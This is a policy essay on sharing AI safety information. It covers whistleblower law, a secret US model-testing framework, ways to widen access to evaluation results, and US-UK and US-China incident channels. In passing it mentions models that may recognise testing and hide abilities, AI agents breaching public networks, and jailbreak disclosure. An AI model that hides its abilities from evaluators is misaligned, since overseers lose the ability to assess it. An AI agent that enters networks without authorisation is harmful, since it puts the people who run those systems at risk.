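California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. They must reasonably believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the bill's safety requirements. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates. An engineer in another department could see the same evidence without qualifying for this protection. California's general whistleblower law covers her only if she reports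 a suspected legal violation.

A US federal trade-secrets law lets people disclose secrets in confidence to an official or lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but building a model with a dangerous ability may not break any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, was drafted to cover serious dangers to public safety as well as lawbreaking.

Company rules can help where the law doesn't. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its scaling policy anonymously to a choice of recipients. If the complaint is about the officer who runs the policy, at least one recipient is a board member. Anthropic (2026) also introduced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI drew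 criticism in 2024 for asking departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing their shares, and it then dropped the practice.

When staff report a concern internally, the company still decides whether the complaint is justified and whether to tell the public. Staff therefore need a secure way to report to a regulator, and then to a legislative committee if the regulator doesn't respond by a fixed date. They could give either body the full wording of a jailbreak, which they shouldn't post online. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining clear whistleblower protections with safe harbours for outside evaluators, since both groups can reveal information that developers don't disclose.

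### The White House's unpublished testing framework

In August 2026 the White House also kept its rules for access to AI models secret. President Trump's June order had called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their strongest models before release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. An official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that it was finished and that the White House would discuss it with industry, but gave no details.

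The White House's framework for testing AI models was still confidential in September, and companies didn't have to reveal whether they had taken part or what the tests had found, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House did not comment for that report. It doesn't seem to have published the framework since, or to have publicly explained the secrecy in detail.

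One reason for secrecy, suggested by a Semafor columnist, is that early access gives the government a head start on what is coming, which could be valuable for cyber attack and defence and is worth keeping private. He also thinks critics overestimate what is hidden, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The first argument supports keeping test findings secret, but the second weakens the case for hiding the criteria, since outside experts could help improve criteria that are still immature.

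Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects that outsiders can't learn which companies are covered, what criteria apply, or who the "trusted partners" with early access are. They therefore couldn't tell a sound approval from a political favour. The same suspicion of political motives arises when the government acts against a model, as it did with Anthropic's in June. The commentary accepts that details useful for a cyberattack should stay secret.

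*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy also gives large companies a competitive advantage. They have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Semafor cites a Politico report that the tests would cover only the top models from US developers, so most small companies may have nothing to comply with yet. But a company that hopes to build such a model can't tell when the rules would start to apply to it.

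Most of the framework could probably be public without revealing how to attack anything:

| Part of the framework | Publish? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Yes | Developers can tell whether they are close to the threshold |
| Which bodies test, and who gets early access | Yes | Outsiders can check their competence and conflicts of interest |
| Types of ability tested and general criteria | Yes | Experts can look for gaps |
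| What follows a bad result, and how to appeal | Yes | Companies can challenge unequal treatment |
| Which models were tested, and for how long | Yes, once released | Customers can tell which models nobody tested |
| Test tasks, methods and detailed results | No | They could help an attacker or let a developer train for the test |
| Intelligence about adversaries | No | It could expose sources |

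Some criteria would need careful wording. "Can the model find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software?" reveals little, but naming a particular control system could show an enemy where the government feels vulnerable. It is less clear whether the exact pass marks should be published, because a developer could aim to score just below the danger level. But the developers with the strongest reason to do that have already seen the framework. Keeping the tasks secret and changing them regularly would make this harder, and both would still be possible if the criteria were published.

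## Including researchers, smaller developers and other governments

If the White House published its criteria, outsiders would know how officials judge a model but not what the tests found. For most frontier models, only the developer, a few hired evaluators and the American and British testing bodies see detailed results. Sharing those results with researchers, smaller companies and other governments would bring more expertise to interpreting them, but would also create more opportunities for a leak.

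### What a small group misses

Outside testers find faults that developers miss. Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

Including a second government also helps if the first does not publish its findings. In December 2026 the British institute published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the model needed 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing to solve a hacking test that the institute had planned to use for several months. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, so if it had been the only government tester, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

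Small groups are also bad at reaching likely victims. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The owner of a small website can take it offline without knowing how such a flaw works, but someone has to tell them it exists. AI developers and security agencies rarely have contact details for a clinic's web manager in another country.

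People outside the laboratories also know things that testers don't. An engineer at a water company knows which controllers nobody has updated since 2012, and can tell whether a simulated attack resembles anything that could happen there.

Legitimacy is another reason to include other governments. In May 2026 European governments were seeking access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). A government that has to accept another country's word about a model can't easily explain to its own citizens why it allowed or restricted that model.

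### The case for keeping the group small

Suppose each person who reads a test file has a 30% chance of spotting a particular error in it and a 2% chance of leaking it within a year, all independently.

| Readers | Chance that someone spots the error | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 33% |

In an example with invented rates, going from 10 readers to 20 adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of finding an error and 15 to the chance of a leak, so "more eyes" stops being a good argument fairly quickly. In practice, readers with the same training miss the same errors, so a water engineer may help more than another laboratory tester. Readers also differ in how likely they are to leak, and one careless office can be more dangerous than ten careful ones.

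Wider sharing may also make testers less candid. Testers who suspect the true success rate is higher than the one they measured might say so in a report for two readers, but leave it out of a report for 20 readers in five countries.

Both objections are reasonable, but they depend on the information being safe where it is now. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies don't have the security to stop an adversary country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, such a country could take a model and run its own tests, so hiding a summary from an ally would protect very little.

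### Six ways to widen access

Most new recipients don't need a copy of the raw data. The main alternatives differ in what they cost and how they fail.

| Method | Best suited to | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Staff to write and redact it | The developer usually chooses what goes in |
| Vetted researcher access | Universities and small evaluators | Checking applicants and supporting them | Slow, and favours well-known institutions |
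| Secure room | Experts who must see the full file | Travel, supervision and checks on notes | Readers can memorise a short secret |
| Queries on data that stay with the holder | Patterns across many tests | Putting everyone's records in the same format | Harmless answers can reveal a secret when combined |
| Rotating expert panel | Disputed claims | Members' time and training | Each rotation adds people who know the details |
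| Alert for defenders | Hospitals, network operators, other governments | Keeping contact lists up to date | Recipients can't check the warning |

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers access to data from very large online platforms. A national regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest, disclose their funding and can protect the data. A platform has 15 days to object that access would expose a security weakness or confidential information, and must then propose another way to provide the data. AI regulators could copy the duty to propose an alternative, since it stops a company from refusing outright. But requiring researchers to belong to a research organisation would exclude some independent hackers who are very good at breaking safeguards.

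A secure room can be as simple as a briefing. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave staff of a House committee a classified briefing about their recent models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The staff could ask questions, but the company decides what to present in a briefing, so it is better to let readers choose which test runs to open. Secure rooms protect long logs much better than they protect jailbreaks, because a reader can remember a one-sentence jailbreak but not thousands of agent actions.

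Running queries on data that stay in place has worked well in medicine. Researchers using OpenSAFELY, created in England during the Covid pandemic, write their programs on made-up patient records. The system then runs the programs on the real records inside the data centres that already hold them, and staff check the totals before releasing them. The first study covered more than 17 million adults. OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of the programs it runs, so outsiders can see what researchers asked.

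AI incident records are much harder to protect because there are so few of them. Suppose six developers have recorded 14 break-ins in total. A researcher who asks for the total and gets 14, then asks for the total without one company and gets 11, can work out that the company had three. The database could prevent this by adding random noise to each answer, a method called differential privacy. With a fairly typical setting, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 3, enough to make a true count of 3 look like 0 or 6. This would hide only whether any single incident is in the records, and hiding a company's whole record would take more noise. A standard deviation of 3 would make no practical difference to a count of 50,000, so the method is better suited to logs of test runs than to lists of incidents.

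A panel can judge a claim without circulating the evidence outside the panel. If it has nine members and replaces three each year, 36 people will have served after ten years, and each will remember some of the evidence they saw. Fixed membership would avoid this but might make the members too friendly with the developers. Assigning only three of the nine to each case would limit what any one person learns.

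Alerts require the least disclosure. After the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that their cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It advised them to disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet, take old systems offline and rehearse their response to an attack. None of this reveals how the model solved the test. Although the institute had tested an earlier version before OpenAI released the model, the findings came out two weeks after the release. OpenAI had added stricter safeguards by then, which reduced the danger, but defenders had still lost two weeks in which they could have prepared.

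A public summary and fast alerts would be enough for most new recipients. Secure rooms and panels are worth their cost when someone has to check a claim that a model is safe.

### What testing institutes can share

Ten other countries have set up bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In April 2024 the institute announced an agreement with its US counterpart to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. It made a narrower agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, covering evaluation practices and research findings.

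Institutes gain most from sharing results when those results disagree. If one institute finds that a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts and another gets 40%, the second probably drew out the ability better, and the first learns that its tests are too weak. Institutes can also divide the work, with one concentrating on biology and another on hacking. Several already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which saves money and makes results easier to compare. Some should still write their own tasks, because if they all ran the same ones, they would miss the same problems.

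Smaller institutes seem keen to join. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that after the British tests of Mythos in April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from them. General advice on running tests is fairly safe to share, but a developer or foreign government will want a promise of equivalent protection before it sends results, meaning that the recipient must protect the information at least as well as the sender does. Governments usually arrange this by matching their secrecy grades, but matching grades doesn't guarantee that the information stays secret. British freedom-of-information law, for example, has an exemption for confidential information from another state, but officials still have to weigh the public interest in releasing it.

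The other usual condition is originator consent, which means that a recipient may not pass information on unless the source agrees. Without this condition, a country that shared something with Britain would in effect be sharing it with all of Britain's partners too.

The consent rule can delay urgent warnings. Suppose the British institute tests an American model and finds that it can break into a controller used by waterworks in Kenya. The institute may need consent from the developer, and also from Washington if the US government arranged the access. If either takes a month to answer, the waterworks stay exposed in the meantime. The 2009 White House secrecy order relaxed a similar rule among US agencies, which may pass newer classified information to each other without asking unless the originator has marked it as needing consent. An agreement between AI institutes could do something similar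 for alerts. Sharing the full finding would still require consent, but the institute could send a short warning, without the method or the model's name, 24 hours after notifying the source.

Recipients can't always keep a promise of confidentiality. In 2010 England's Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs about US intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The foreign secretary had objected that publication would damage intelligence sharing, but a US court had already made similar findings public. Parliament limited such disclosures in 2013. Institutes should tell partners in advance what a court could force the institutes to release.

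### Washington and the British testers

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior US official defended the request by pointing out that the companies are American, and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

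A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The British government said publicly that the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and the companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Its reply didn't address the request directly.

Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving the institute access, which ITPro describes as a first for an Anthropic model. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access at the time. Butcher attributes this to the White House's instruction, but Anthropic reportedly gave the institute no explanation, so the cause is uncertain. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public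 release that month.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced the next day that the institute would keep its access. The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between two press reports, so the restriction may have lasted longer. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

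The US government had a sensible reason to want access first, since a model that finds unknown flaws could be used against US networks. But British hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, and they stay exposed while US agencies make repairs. President Trump's June order already lets developers give the US government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An agreement with Britain could set a shorter limit, guarantee Britain access some days before the public launch, and require immediate warning of any flaw that threatens lives.

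Britain's institute has no legal power to make companies share models, but Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. If the US government had forbidden the test, however, the developer would have to stay out of the British market or break one country's rules.

### What the US and China could tell each other

The White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the US and China would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both the next day but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". The sentences about the channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), don't specify what counts as an incident or how soon a warning is due.

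Progress since then has been modest. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover best practices for testing advanced models and the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working.

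Such a channel would be most useful for preventing mistaken blame. Suppose an American company's test agent breaks into a Chinese power company. The Chinese defenders see commands coming from US servers and could easily conclude that the US government is attacking. Within an hour, an American official calls to explain whose agent it was, when the company stopped it and which network addresses it used. The call reveals little that the victim couldn't eventually find in its own logs.

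A government behind a deliberate attack could make the same call, so the Chinese side would need evidence. The explanation becomes more believable, though still unproven, if the intrusion stopped when the caller says it did and the list includes addresses the victim had missed.

Rivals have made similar agreements before. In 1971 the US and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. But a channel doesn't work if nobody answers, and in February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel therefore needs duty officers with standing orders to take the call, however bad relations are.

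The US government also has to know about an incident before it can warn anyone. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach, and US developers have no general federal duty to report such events. The reporting system the Super Intelligence Force is designing would therefore have to come first, and China would need an equivalent.

The two countries have good reasons to share very little else. Methods for drawing out a model's hacking ability would help the other side's attackers, and a list of vulnerable systems would help them more. Ways to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested are better suited to sharing, since both governments want to know whether their own models are hiding something. Even this could be difficult. The US tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent still describes a US technological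 lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Countries without a developer, and models anyone can download

The Seoul commitments favour a company's home government, so most countries have no claim to confidential test results. These countries can't realistically gain one by building a rival developer of their own. In a white paper for the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski argue that competing head-to-head with the US and China is all but impossible even for Britain.

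A government that buys an AI service could use the contract to require the developer to notify it within 72 hours of finding that an agent has entered a public network, and to name someone who will answer questions. Small countries have little bargaining power alone, but several could buy together. They could also share a testing institute, which would need fewer specialists than one in each country. In return, they can supply incident records and tests in languages that the large institutes don't cover.

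Agreements between institutes need to cover incidents as well as research. Australia signed its agreement with Britain a month before an OpenAI agent breached the country's health data portal in June, but an agreement on research findings doesn't oblige any developer to report a breach.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need warnings earlier than others because they can't withdraw a model after releasing it. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays at its current size, defenders will have roughly half a year between the first closed model with a dangerous hacking skill and one that any criminal can download. The estimate covers only hacking, and the gap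 could be quite different for biology.

Yet the US government planned to review only closed models, according to three people cited in giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. An institute could offer open-weight developers a confidential test before release and tell them which dangerous abilities it found without revealing its methods. The institute would have to pay for the staff, and a developer could ignore the result unless a law or a customer required otherwise. Both models in the British comparison come from Chinese companies, which may hesitate to give an unreleased model to a Western government.

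Smaller developers could also receive warnings about jailbreaks without joining the full exchange among the six large companies. The sender would need to check that the recipient runs a model and has someone who can fix the flaw, because an attacker could easily register a start-up to get the warnings.
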